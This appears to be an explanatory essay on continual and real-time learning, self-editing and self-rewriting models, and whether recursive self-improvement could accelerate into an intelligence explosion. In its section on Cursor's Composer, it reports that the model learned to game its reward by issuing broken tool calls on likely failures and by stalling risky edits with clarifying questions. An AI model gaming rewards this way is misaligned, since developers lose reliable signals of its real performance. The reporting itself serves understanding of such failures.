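| Task A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Task A, then task B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task A, then task B with a penalty for change | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both tasks together | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on task A raises both weights to 1. Training on task B then lowers *u* to zero, because *u* is the only weight that affects B's output. The network now solves B, but its answer on A has fallen from 2 to 1. Nothing in the training on B could have prevented this, because it included no data from task A.

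The last row shows that one setting of the weights solves both tasks, so a lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting. The network finds that setting if the training data include both tasks. Developers of large models can reduce forgetting by replaying old data along with the new, as Yang did. According to Luo and colleagues, replay is also a common protection against forgetting in robotics. But replay adds computation to every update, and a company that wanted to protect everything a model knew would have to choose samples to represent trillions of tokens.

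Another option is to penalise changes to the weights. In the third row, the algorithm minimises *u*² + (*u* − 1)², the squared error on task B plus a penalty for moving *u* away from 1. The minimum is at *u* = 0.5, so the network is half wrong on both tasks. A larger penalty would protect A more but make B harder to learn. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which preserves old abilities, and plasticity, which allows new ones.

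A network can also lose plasticity even when no penalty is applied during training. After long training on changing data, it may learn new tasks more slowly than a fresh network would. One cause is that some units come to output zero for every input. The usual training algorithm then stops changing the weights leading into those units, and replaying old data does not revive them. A model that learned for years would have to avoid this problem as well as forgetting.

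*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) handles the trade-off by checking each update before accepting it. The system sets a limit on damage to the model and rejects updates that exceed it. Hoy and Celik measured damage in three ways: the loss of correct answers, the loss of confidence in them, and the overall change in the model's output probabilities. The checks reduced forgetting in a model with 7 billion weights. However, versions whose output probabilities had changed by the same amount could differ in accuracy, so a developer cannot tell which abilities a model has lost from a single measure of how much it has changed.

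### How much today's models forget

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting with invented facts that no model could have known. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 20 such facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. Some questions required the model to use a fact, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

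The results depended heavily on the training material. The model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly when each fact came as one statement repeated in two formats, and 46% when each fact came with 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences. A model that had the relevant fact in its prompt answered 91% correctly, although under more lenient grading.

O'Neill and colleagues then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and changed the teaching method for each part separately. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points. The method used for the first fact had no clear effect on its retention. This suggests that the developer of a deployed model cannot protect a fact by teaching it carefully if later updates lack varied examples.

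They also tried to keep successive updates from interfering with each other by making them change the network in separate mathematical directions. The updates overlapped less, but this made little difference to accuracy on the harder questions, which was 46.7% with the method and 44.4% without it.

Forgetting was not always complete. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which the model now got every question wrong, after training on repeated statements. The model still assigned those statements a higher probability than it had before learning them, and a median of 69% of the original increase remained. Some knowledge that seems lost may therefore still be in the model but unusable in its answers, which could make it easier to recover.

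### Three ways to keep a system learning

A company that wants its product to learn from use can update the model's weights after every conversation, collect experience and retrain the model at intervals, or leave the weights alone and store what the system learns elsewhere.

| Method | What it retains | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on deployment data at intervals | Whatever the developer selects and the training absorbs | All users, once the new version replaces the old |
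| Updating weights from each user's experience | Patterns in one user's tasks, subject to forgetting | One user's copy |
| Storing notes or skills outside the weights | The exact text or code, until someone deletes it | Every copy with access to the store |

Retraining fits most easily into how companies already work. A participant in *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* imagines a million copies of a future Claude Opus 9 each gaining a week of experience, about 19,000 years in total, which the company uses to pretrain Opus 10 a month later. The participant compares this with human history, in which knowledge accumulated even though individuals died, because each generation taught the next. On this view, individual copies' inability to learn may not limit the long-term growth of knowledge.

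The comparison works better for common lessons than for rare ones. If thousands of copies run into the same software bug, the new model will probably learn to avoid it. But a detail that matters to one company may appear only once in the data, and the experiment with invented facts suggests that a model learns little it can use from a bare statement. A copy may also need that detail within days, before next month's model is available.

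Updating weights for each user avoids the wait. It would be far too expensive to store a complete model for every user, so developers can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights *W* and trains a small addition:

*W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The company can load a different addition for each user while everyone shares the main weights, but what the model learns from one user doesn't carry over to the others. Merging all the additions into the shared model would bring back interference, which was already serious after 20 facts.

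Notes avoid that problem because adding a file does not change the weights. A coding agent might record that a certain test fails on Mondays, or save a program it wrote for reuse. In robotics, Luo and colleagues describe Zetta, a system that collects recovery procedures, written as code, around a frozen controller. People can read these records, correct them and delete mistakes, none of which is easy with weights. If the company replaces the model, the new one can still read the old records, whereas a LoRA addition fits only the weights it was trained with.

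Notes help only if the model finds the right one and knows what to do with it. They work well for facts, as the 91% for facts in the prompt suggests, but less well for skills that take long practice. A model that reads a thousand pages on chess strategy does not become a strong player, because it still chooses each move with the same weights.

Whether stored notes count as continual learning depends on whether theNOTE-keeping system or the model inside it has to do the learning. The system as a whole learns, retains the lessons and keeps its earlier abilities, so it meets the definition used here. It doesn't meet Yang's version, because the model itself learns nothing. A company that advertises continual learning could be using either definition.

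### Models that write their own updates

Most recent research tries to update the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", typically a list of things that follow from the passage. An ordinary training algorithm then uses the self-edit to update the model's weights. The researchers test the update by asking the model questions about the passage without showing it again.

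Reinforcement learning improves the self-edits. The model writes several, the researchers try updating it with each one, and the model trains on those that led to the best answers. The researchers discard the trial updates at this stage, so the training improves only the model's ability to write self-edits.

For single passages, the unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Training on self-edits from a model without the reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%, and training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. SEAL reached 47.0%. It also did best when the model learned 200 passages in one training run, although its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

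These conditions are easier than those in deployment. SEAL's reinforcement learning needs questions and answers for every passage, which ordinary documents lack. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves training and evaluating a whole model. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. They had not built in any protection against forgetting, so such protection might still prevent the decline.

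*Nested Learning* (2025) seeks a remedy in the network's design. Its model, Hope, replaces ordinary layers with a "continuum memory system" whose parts update at different rates, so some can adapt quickly while others hold older knowledge more firmly. The paper compares Hope with standard architectures on continual learning, long documents and general language tasks, and examines how to turn an existing pretrained model into a continual learner. If the approach works at large scale, developers could set the balance between stability and plasticity separately for each part of a model.

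In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues reported a model that changes itself without any training algorithm. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a limited number of test runs. The model wrote code that changed some of the weights directly, then compared its answers with and without the change. Before accepting an edit, it saw the result of one further test on problems it could not otherwise use.

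Over eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times. Two of the three edits it submitted produced statistically significant gains, and the better one raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family failed, including one with 9 billion weights that submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The gain is permanent and requires no extra computation for later answers, but it may not consist of new mathematical knowledge. After the edit, fewer answers reached the length limit. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model solved the problem. Breaking such loops lets the model use abilities it already has. The model also learned from a prepared set of graded problems rather than from its work for users.

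### Whether continual learning is recursive

Continual learning arguably counts as RSI because a model uses the same weights to act and to learn. If it learns to explain things more clearly, it can write better notes and training material for itself. If it learns to plan, it can choose tasks that teach it more. Each lesson could then make the next one easier, without anyone building a new model.

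A deployed model that keeps learning fails the strict test of recursion if its learning rule stays the same throughout. For example, a customer-service model that trained every night on the day's complaints could improve for years without any change to its training procedure.

The definition by Abel and colleagues covers both an agent that learns forever in the same way and one that keeps getting better at learning. Their learning rule σ can depend on the entire history, so a procedure that revises itself after every lesson still counts as one rule. Researchers would need something like a swap test to tell the two agents apart.

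SEAL has part of the structure required for recursive self-improvement. Learning a new passage changes the weights that SEAL uses to write its next self-edit, so one update can affect the next. That effect could be harmful, and when SEAL was tested on successive passages, its performance on earlier ones declined. The algorithm that trains SEAL to write self-edits also stays fixed.

Fan and colleagues consider self-rewriting a necessary step toward RSI. Their experiment does not show recursion, because all eight sessions started from the original weights and none built on an earlier session's edits. Calling self-rewriting necessary also seems too strong, since an AI that designs better successors doesn't have to change its own weights.

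Forecasters who take RSI seriously also disagree about how much continual learning matters. Some regard its absence as the clearest limit on RSI today. Agents can already improve their own tools and instructions a little, but they forget too quickly and lose track of long contexts, so the gains do not accumulate. These forecasters still consider the small gains important, because self-improvement that is weak now could grow quickly once developers remove these limits.

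Others reply that much improvement after deployment is not RSI, and that RSI does not have to happen after deployment. They would reserve the term for improvement that eventually goes far beyond present-day civilisation, a much stricter definition than Ord's. They expect the shortest route to be automating routine AI research inside companies. This automated research can use reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers, which they regard as the only current method that gives language models a wide range of deep skills. Methods that work after release cannot yet make a model good at chess or fluent in a new branch of mathematics.

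Both sides could accept that continual learning would help indirectly. An AI system doing research would waste less time if it remembered last month's failed experiments, even if it gained no deeper skills. The two sides disagree about whether learning from use can ever produce skills as deep as those from large-scale training. So far the experiments favour the doubters, since they involve short passages, 20 invented facts and a model that stopped repeating itself. But they used fairly small models and little computing power, so they are weaker evidence of what a leading company could do if it trained on millions of real tasks every night.

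### Agent-2

*AI 2027*, the fictional scenario in which Agent-4 creates Agent-5, also includes a model that does something like this. A company called OpenBrain designs Agent-2 so that its training never really ends. Every day, the company replaces the model's weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. At first, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for its own AI research and does not release it to the public.

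Agent-2 can be described as one model that learns, since it keeps its name, its job and most of its knowledge from day to day. It can equally be described as a chain of successors, since each version helps to produce the next and then goes out of use. If a successor has to be a separate model, Agent-2 is a continual learner, because each day's weights are the previous day's weights after further training.

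That answer depends on whether OpenBrain updates the existing network or trains a new one, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If OpenBrain had enough computing power to train a new network from scratch every night on all the data collected so far, the staff would find an equally capable Agent-2 each morning, but each version would be a successor to the last. The imagined step from Opus 9 to Opus 10 is the same procedure with a month between versions. The distinction between continual learning and training a successor therefore becomes less clear as the time between versions shrinks and more of the old model carries over.

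Agent-2 also differs from the usual picture of a model that learns on the job, because much of its training consists of video games, coding challenges and research tasks that the company provides. It learns while it is in use, but not necessarily from that use, so a user who teaches it something one day cannot assume it will know it the next.

Agent-2's work on AI research could make its improvement recursive, but the daily updates alone do not. If Agent-2 finds a better training algorithm and OpenBrain uses it for the daily updates, Agent-2 has changed how it will learn from then on. With frozen weights, Agent-2 could still have found the algorithm, but OpenBrain would have had to wait until it trained the next model to benefit from it.

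Daily updates also make testing harder. If a thorough safety evaluation takes two weeks, the tested version will be 14 updates old by the time the results arrive. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that some technical alignment research assumes frozen weights. Agent-2's evaluators would need to know how far one day's results still apply to later versions.

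## Learning in real time

The fictional Agent-2 gets new weights every night, so what it learns from Monday's work can help it on Tuesday at the earliest. Real-time learning is faster, but the term has no settled definition, so how much faster depends on who is using it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, calls a training loop "real-time" although one round takes about five hours. Workday, a business software company, uses "real-time learning" for a process that happens while a model is still reading its input. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "test-time" learning instead, and includes both improvements that help with the current input and ones that build up over the whole period of use.

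Under the working definition, a model learns in real time if what it learns during a task affects how it does the rest of that task. Suppose a user invents a card game, explains the rules to a model and plays twenty hands against it. The model has learned in real time if it plays the last hands better because of what happened in the earlier ones. An improvement that appears a month later, because the developer trained a new version on the recorded games, would not count as real-time learning.

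Real-time learning is different from access to live data, though people sometimes confuse the two. A chatbot with a search tool can report last night's football results, but it processes the page like any other text and doesn't get better at anything. Search can supply material for learning, as when a model finds the manual for an unfamiliar program and then uses the program correctly. But the material doesn't have to be recent, and a manual from 1995 would work just as well.

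Releasing new versions frequently is also different from learning in real time. A company that released a new version every morning would keep its product up to date, but each version might still be unable to adapt during a conversation. Niu and colleagues similarly attribute an improvement to training if it becomes available only through a separate, offline process such as later fine-tuning.

### In-context learning

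A model with frozen weights can learn the card game because of a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values in those proportions:

output = Σ *α*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *α*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ)

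When the user explains that sevens beat kings, the model stores keys and values for those words. If a king appears on the table 2,000 words later, its query can match those keys, and the rule then influences which card the model plays. The store of keys and values is all that changes, since the weights that compute them and the queries stay the same. The store grows with every token, so long sessions need more memory and computation, and the model can no longer use it once the context is cleared.

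### Fast weights

A network with fast weights has an additional set of connections that change during a sequence and then fade. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, updated them at every step with the rule

*A*(*t*) = *λA*(*t* − 1) + *ηh*(*t*)*h*(*t*)ᵀ

*h*(*t*) lists how active each unit of the network is at step *t*, and *A* contains a fast connection between every pair of units. The first term shrinks all connections a little, and the second strengthens those between units that are active together. Ba and colleagues usually set *λ* to 0.95 and *η* to 0.5. If two units both have an activity of 1, the second term adds 0.5 to the connection between them. Twenty steps later, that increase has shrunk to about 0.18, unless the units have been active together again. All fast connections start each sequence at zero, while the ordinary "slow" weights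 keep their values from training.

Multiplying the current activity by *A* brings back earlier patterns, with more weight on those that are recent and similar to the current one. To test this, Ba and colleagues gave networks strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct response is 9, the digit that followed the letter c. A network with 20 units and fast weights made errors on 1.8% of the strings, compared with 61% for an LSTM, an established type of network with memory. With 100 units, neither made any errors. Fast weights help most in small networks because *H* units can store information in only *H* activities but in *H*² connections.

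Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote that paper, thinks today's models still lack this ability. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from 2024, he pointed out that people who hear the word "cucumber" will recognise it more easily in a noisy recording five minutes later. He believes that temporary changes to the connections between neurons hold this memory, because the brain doesn't have enough neurons to keep some active for every recent word. Most artificial networks change at only two speeds, with their activities changing with each input and their weights changing slowly during training.

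Hinton said that models lack fast weights for reasons of efficiency. Chips process many texts at once by multiplying them all by the same weights, which is impossible if each text changes the weights in its own way. He was still pointing out the lack of fast weights in May 2026, when he spoke at a New York conference held by the AI company Sana (2026). According to Workday, he said of current models, "What they're missing at present is fast weights".

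The standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has no fast weights, but other designs do. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), researchers typically replace attention with fast-weight layers and leave the rest of the transformer unchanged. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) contrasts a fast-weight memory, which stays the same size however long the text is, with the growing store of keys and values used by standard attention. Ba and colleagues had already shown that their fast weights were mathematically equivalent to a form of attention to past activity. Standard transformers therefore get much of the same effect by storing the past in full.

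Newer designs can also correct what they have stored. One of them, DeltaNet, looks up what its fast weights *W* currently return for a key and adjusts them by the error (in slightly simplified notation):

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *η*(*v* − *W*ₜ₋₁*k*)*k*ᵀ

If the user announces halfway through the evening that sevens now lose to kings, a purely additive rule would add the new association to the old one. DeltaNet's rule instead moves the stored answer towards the new one. This update is exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on the squared error ½‖*v* − *Wk*‖², so such a network is in effect training a small part of itself on the text as it reads.

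### Test-time training

Test-time training trains a model's ordinary weights while the model is in use. Niu and colleagues trace the approach to Sun and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a model can improve by training on test inputs without knowing the correct answers. The system turns an input into an exercise, for example by hiding part of it and having the model reconstruct the missing part. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the exercise, and the model then handles the original input with the adjusted weights. Some systems update all the weights, while others change only a few layers or a small low-rank addition to the weights.

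Finding an exercise that improves the answers people want is difficult. Besides reconstruction, researchers have rewarded models for being confident, for giving consistent answers to altered versions of an input, or for giving answers that an outside tool or user accepts. Confidence and consistency are easy to measure, but a model can be confidently and consistently wrong, and training on these signals may reinforce its mistakes.

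### Test-Time Recursive Self-Improvement

Earlier methods mostly rely on self-consistency, in which a model solves a problem many times independently and the most frequent answer is taken as correct. If most attempts share the same error, that answer is wrong, and training on it makes the error more common. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method meant to avoid this, called Test-Time Recursive Self-Improvement (TT-RSI), in which the model instead builds on its earlier attempts, first in its context and then in its weights.

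In the in-context stage, the model solves a problem and then receives it again along with its complete previous solution. The prompt labels that solution "a previous attempt" without indicating whether it is correct, and includes an instruction to solve the problem independently. The model does this ten times, each time with only the latest of its solutions in the prompt, and its eleventh attempt provides the final answer. Niu and colleagues would probably call this stage test-time scaling, their term for gains from extra computation that leave no lasting change in the model.

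Whether such refinement helps depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If these happen with probabilities *f* and *b*, an accuracy of *p* becomes

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

after one refinement and eventually settles at *f*/(*f* + *b*). For a model with 4 billion weights, Wu and colleagues measured an *f* of 3.8% and a *b* of 2.0% on two competitions from 2026, and estimated that accuracy would settle at about 65%. It actually rose from 53.8% to 63.6% over ten refinements. When the prompt included only the previous final answer, accuracy reached just 59.3%, and when the prompt told the model to check and correct its work, 60.4%.

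The in-weight stage transfers these gains to the weights through distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and the student is the copy being trained. The student writes a solution *a*₁ and a refinement *a*₂, then answers the question again without either in its context. The teacher, which has *a*₁ in its context, assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in this new answer, and the training algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns to answer on its first attempt the way the teacher would after reading an earlier one.

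A parallel exercise improves the student's ability to refine answers by giving *a*₁ to the student and *a*₂ to the teacher. In another exercise, a teacher given *a*₂ guides the student's fresh answers, with more weight on the tokens where *a*₂ changes the teacher's predictions most. Wu and colleagues use the correct answers only for scoring.

The tests covered three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on five sets of competition mathematics problems: AIME 2025 and 2026, HMMT 2025 and 2026, and BRUMO 2025. The competing method that did best on average was TTPO, which trains on solutions chosen by majority vote. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

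| Method | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| Original model with ten refinements | 39.7 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| TTPO training, one attempt | 40.0 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| In-weight stage, one attempt | 42.0 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| TTPO training with voting | 44.7 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Full TT-RSI | 50.5 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

The full method gained an average of 13.9 percentage points over the original models and 4.8 over TTPO with voting, which generated the same amount of text per question. When each method had only one attempt, TT-RSI's training beat TTPO's by about 2.2 points, so a good part of the lead probably comes from refining answers instead of voting on them.

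Wu and colleagues also checked whether training could overcome a wrong majority. The original 4-billion-weight model attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times, and its most frequent answer was wrong on six problems. After training, the most frequent answer was right on two of those six, but it must have become wrong on two others, because the total number of problems with a correct majority stayed at 24. The share of individual answers that were correct still rose, from 66.6% to 71.4%.

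The model trains on the same questions it later answers. With 100 updates and 32 questions per update, it practises each AIME problem about a hundred times. Each update takes 8.5 to 10 minutes on four chips, so training takes 14 to 17 hours. The in-weight stage therefore counts as real-time learning only if the task is the whole set of problems.

Some of the improvement carries over to new problems. After training on AIME 2026, the 4-billion-weight model's average on three other problem sets rose from 48.6% to 51.0%. After training on HMMT 2026, its average on another three rose from 65.3% to 68.3%. In the main tests, each training run started from the original model and used only one problem set, so the results don't show whether one model could keep learning from set after set.

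### Whether TT-RSI is recursive

TT-RSI does have a feedback loop, because each updated student writes the solutions for its next update. Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by having the original model write all the solutions. This lowered final accuracy from 83.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2026 and from 51.5% to 47.7% on HMMT 2026. Better students thus produce better training material, at least on these two small problem sets.

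However, the method that turns this material into new weights never changes. The teacher stays frozen, and people chose the exercises, the training algorithm and the number of updates. TT-RSI therefore fails the strict test of recursion for the same reason as AlphaZero, unless better learning material counts as a better way of learning. The comparison of solution writers is also not a swap test, because the two runs involve different students.

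The paper's theory suggests a limit. Under idealised assumptions, the two basic exercises alone would make the student's *k*-th attempt after *n* updates equivalent to the original model's (*n* + 1)*k*-th attempt. After nine updates, its first attempt would match the original's tenth, and its second would match the original's twentieth. Refinement becomes more powerful, as one would want from a recursive process, but it adds almost nothing once attempts near the accuracy the original model would reach if it kept refining forever, which every attempt approaches as updates continue.

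The measurements roughly fit this account. Full TT-RSI brought the 4-billion-weight model to an average of 67.4% on AIME and HMMT 2026, slightly above the estimated limit of 65%. The limit may not be exact, because real training only approximates the theory. Still, the method mainly appears to speed up gains the model could have made eventually, and it is "recursive self-improvement" in the loose sense.

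### Products that update within hours

At least one company says it updates the weights of a deployed product several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, Tab gets a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

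0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of success. The algorithm needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

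Cursor then extended the approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version "as often as every five hours". The online course Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests whether the model has got worse. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one.

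Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures without margins of error or the number of updates behind them. They suggest a modest overall improvement but don't show how much each five-hour round contributes.

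Composer also learned habits that Cursor did not want. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. The model's behaviour prompted improvements to the training process, but engineers made them by noticing both habits and changing the reward.

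Composer's updates are fast for continual learning, but they don't usually meet the working definition of real-time learning. If a programmer rejects an edit in the morning, the rejection may influence the version released that afternoon, when the programmer has probably moved on to something else. One person's feedback also has little effect, because the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches, each pooling responses from many users.

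### What remains after the task

A model that learns the invented card game in one evening but forgets it when the session ends starts the next evening as a beginner. If it needs 20 hands to become competent, then over 100 evenings it will play 2,000 hands just to reach the same level 100 times. Fast learning alone can't produce RSI for the same reason, since an improvement can help with the next one only if it still exists when work on the next one begins.

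A developer could save the session's contents and reload them the next evening. This preserves the rules and the record of play, but the context grows each time, and the record, like stored notes, cannot replace practice. Some people who follow the field expect the first products sold as continual learners to work this way, with a very long context and no deeper learning than today's models achieve within one session. Saved fast weights would take up a fixed amount of space, but new material would gradually displace the old. Test-time training can leave its changes in the ordinary weights, where later updates may cause forgetting, as in any model that keeps learning after release.

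Retaining what was learned after a task ends matters less as tasks get longer. An agent that spends six days on one research project can use Monday's failed experiment on Thursday if the lesson is still in its context or fast weights. If a project lasted a year, learning during the project could provide most of what people want from continual learning. Composer could also receive several updates during a project of a few days. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer work.

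### The three criteria compared

The table below compares the three criteria by what changes, what is retained, who makes the change and how long a round takes. For each criterion, the last row gives a system that meets only that criterion. In that row, learning is real-time only if weights change during the task. Any language model can learn in context, so if in-context learning counted, Composer and OpenAI's planned researcher would meet the real-time criterion too.

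No existing system fully meets the criterion for training a successor, so the example is the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028, assuming its own weights stay frozen. Composer meets the criterion for continual learning, as far as Cursor's tests can show. It does not develop its own successors, and Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot.

| | Training a successor | Continual learning | Real-time learning |
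|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of a new model | The deployed model's weights or stored memory | The context, fast weights or ordinary weights |
| What is retained | Whatever the new model absorbs in training | Lessons from many tasks, along with earlier abilities | Possibly nothing after the task |
| Who makes the change | The earlier model, in place of human researchers | Usually a training process that people designed | The network as it runs, or a training algorithm |
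| How long a round takes | Months at present | Hours to months | Less than the length of the task |
| System that meets only this criterion | OpenAI's planned automated researcher, with frozen weights | Cursor's Composer | The fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues |

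## Whether the loop speeds up

A system can meet any of the three criteria without causing an intelligence explosion, because each round of improvement may gain less than the last. Good's argument doesn't address this possibility. According to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise in 2010 that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which would help fill this gap. Even this premise may not be enough to guarantee an explosion if each new design is harder to find than the last.

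### The growth equation

Forecasters often describe the loop with one equation, in which *A* is the capability of AI and *t* is time:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much current capability affects the speed. Doubling capability multiplies the speed by 1.4 if *r* is 0.5, by 2 if *r* is 1, and by 2.8 if *r* is 1.5. If *r* is 0, current capability has no effect on the speed, so capability grows steadily, as it does with a fixed improver.

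The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year.

| *r* | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 20.1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | No value |

In the last row, *A* equals 1/(1 − *t*/2)², and the denominator reaches zero after two years. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity, and capability passes every finite number before then.

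In all three rows, better AI speeds up work on AI, so each row describes a feedback loop. But the growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 40% a year after three years when *r* is 0.5, stays at 100% when *r* is 1, and keeps rising when *r* is 1.5.

Economists derive *r* from two effects that slow research down. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress if they duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by 2 to the power *λ*, where *λ* is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find. For a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2 to the power *β*. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that *A* measures how efficiently it uses them. Each doubling of *A* then also doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Combining the effects gives

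*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this version describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Forecasters who use the equation think it may fit well for a while, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food. Chips, learning algorithms and training data could each limit how far capability grows. According to Ord, even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

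A measure of capability can still go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If *A* is the average time between a system's mistakes, *A* becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes on the tasks in question, even if the system can't do anything else.

### Generation time

In practice, improvement comes in rounds, although the equation treats it as continuous. A laboratory has to finish a better model before that model can help with the next one. In August 2026, Ord argued that forecasters had neglected the length of these rounds, which he calls the generation time.

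If the generation time is fixed, there can be no vertical asymptote, however fast the gains grow, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose capability starts at 2 and squares itself every six months, going to 4, 16, 256 and so on. After five years it is a finite number with 309 digits.

The same thing happens to the last row of the table if AI can use its improvements only once a year. Capability then rises from 1 to 2 after one year, 4.8 after two and 15.4 after three. In the continuous version, it grows past every limit within two years.

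A vertical asymptote becomes possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on would fit infinitely many rounds into one year. The gains would not have to grow, since adding 1 to capability in each round would take it past every finite number. But rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not produce an asymptote, because their total length has no limit. Ord proves that a singularity requires both the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity.

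Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If the halving rounds in the example could not take less than a day, the first eight would take almost the whole year, and after that there would be one round a day. With a fixed percentage gain per round, growth would then become steadily exponential. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would first be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened the rounds, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

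Hardly anyone expected what this result rules out, so it offers little reassurance. Ord stresses that if AI made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. His argument is more useful for interpreting evidence. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the figures would fit a curve that keeps accelerating but has no vertical asymptote. They would also fit the usual equation, and an observer who assumed it would infer that *r* was above 1 and predict a singularity.

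### Rounds of months, days and seconds

The three criteria involve very different generation times. Training a successor takes months, a deployed model could receive new weights every day, and a model that learns in real time can adapt within seconds. If only generation time mattered, real-time learning would be the most likely route to an explosion.

However, shorter rounds usually change less. Ord's examples of feedback loops take decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for better pretraining, and seconds for an agent's scaffold. The fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold might improve at first, but Ord expects it to stall soon if the model inside stayed the same.

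A calculation that shortens the rounds should not assume that the gain per round stays the same. A process that gains 10% per round and has two rounds a year improves by a factor of 1.21 in a year. If it gained 10% every day, it would improve by a factor of about 10¹⁵. But a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments in six months runs only five or six a day, and switching to daily rounds does not let it run more. A daily loop would match the factor of 1.21 a year by gaining only about 0.05% per round, and a one-minute loop would match it by gaining about 0.00004%.

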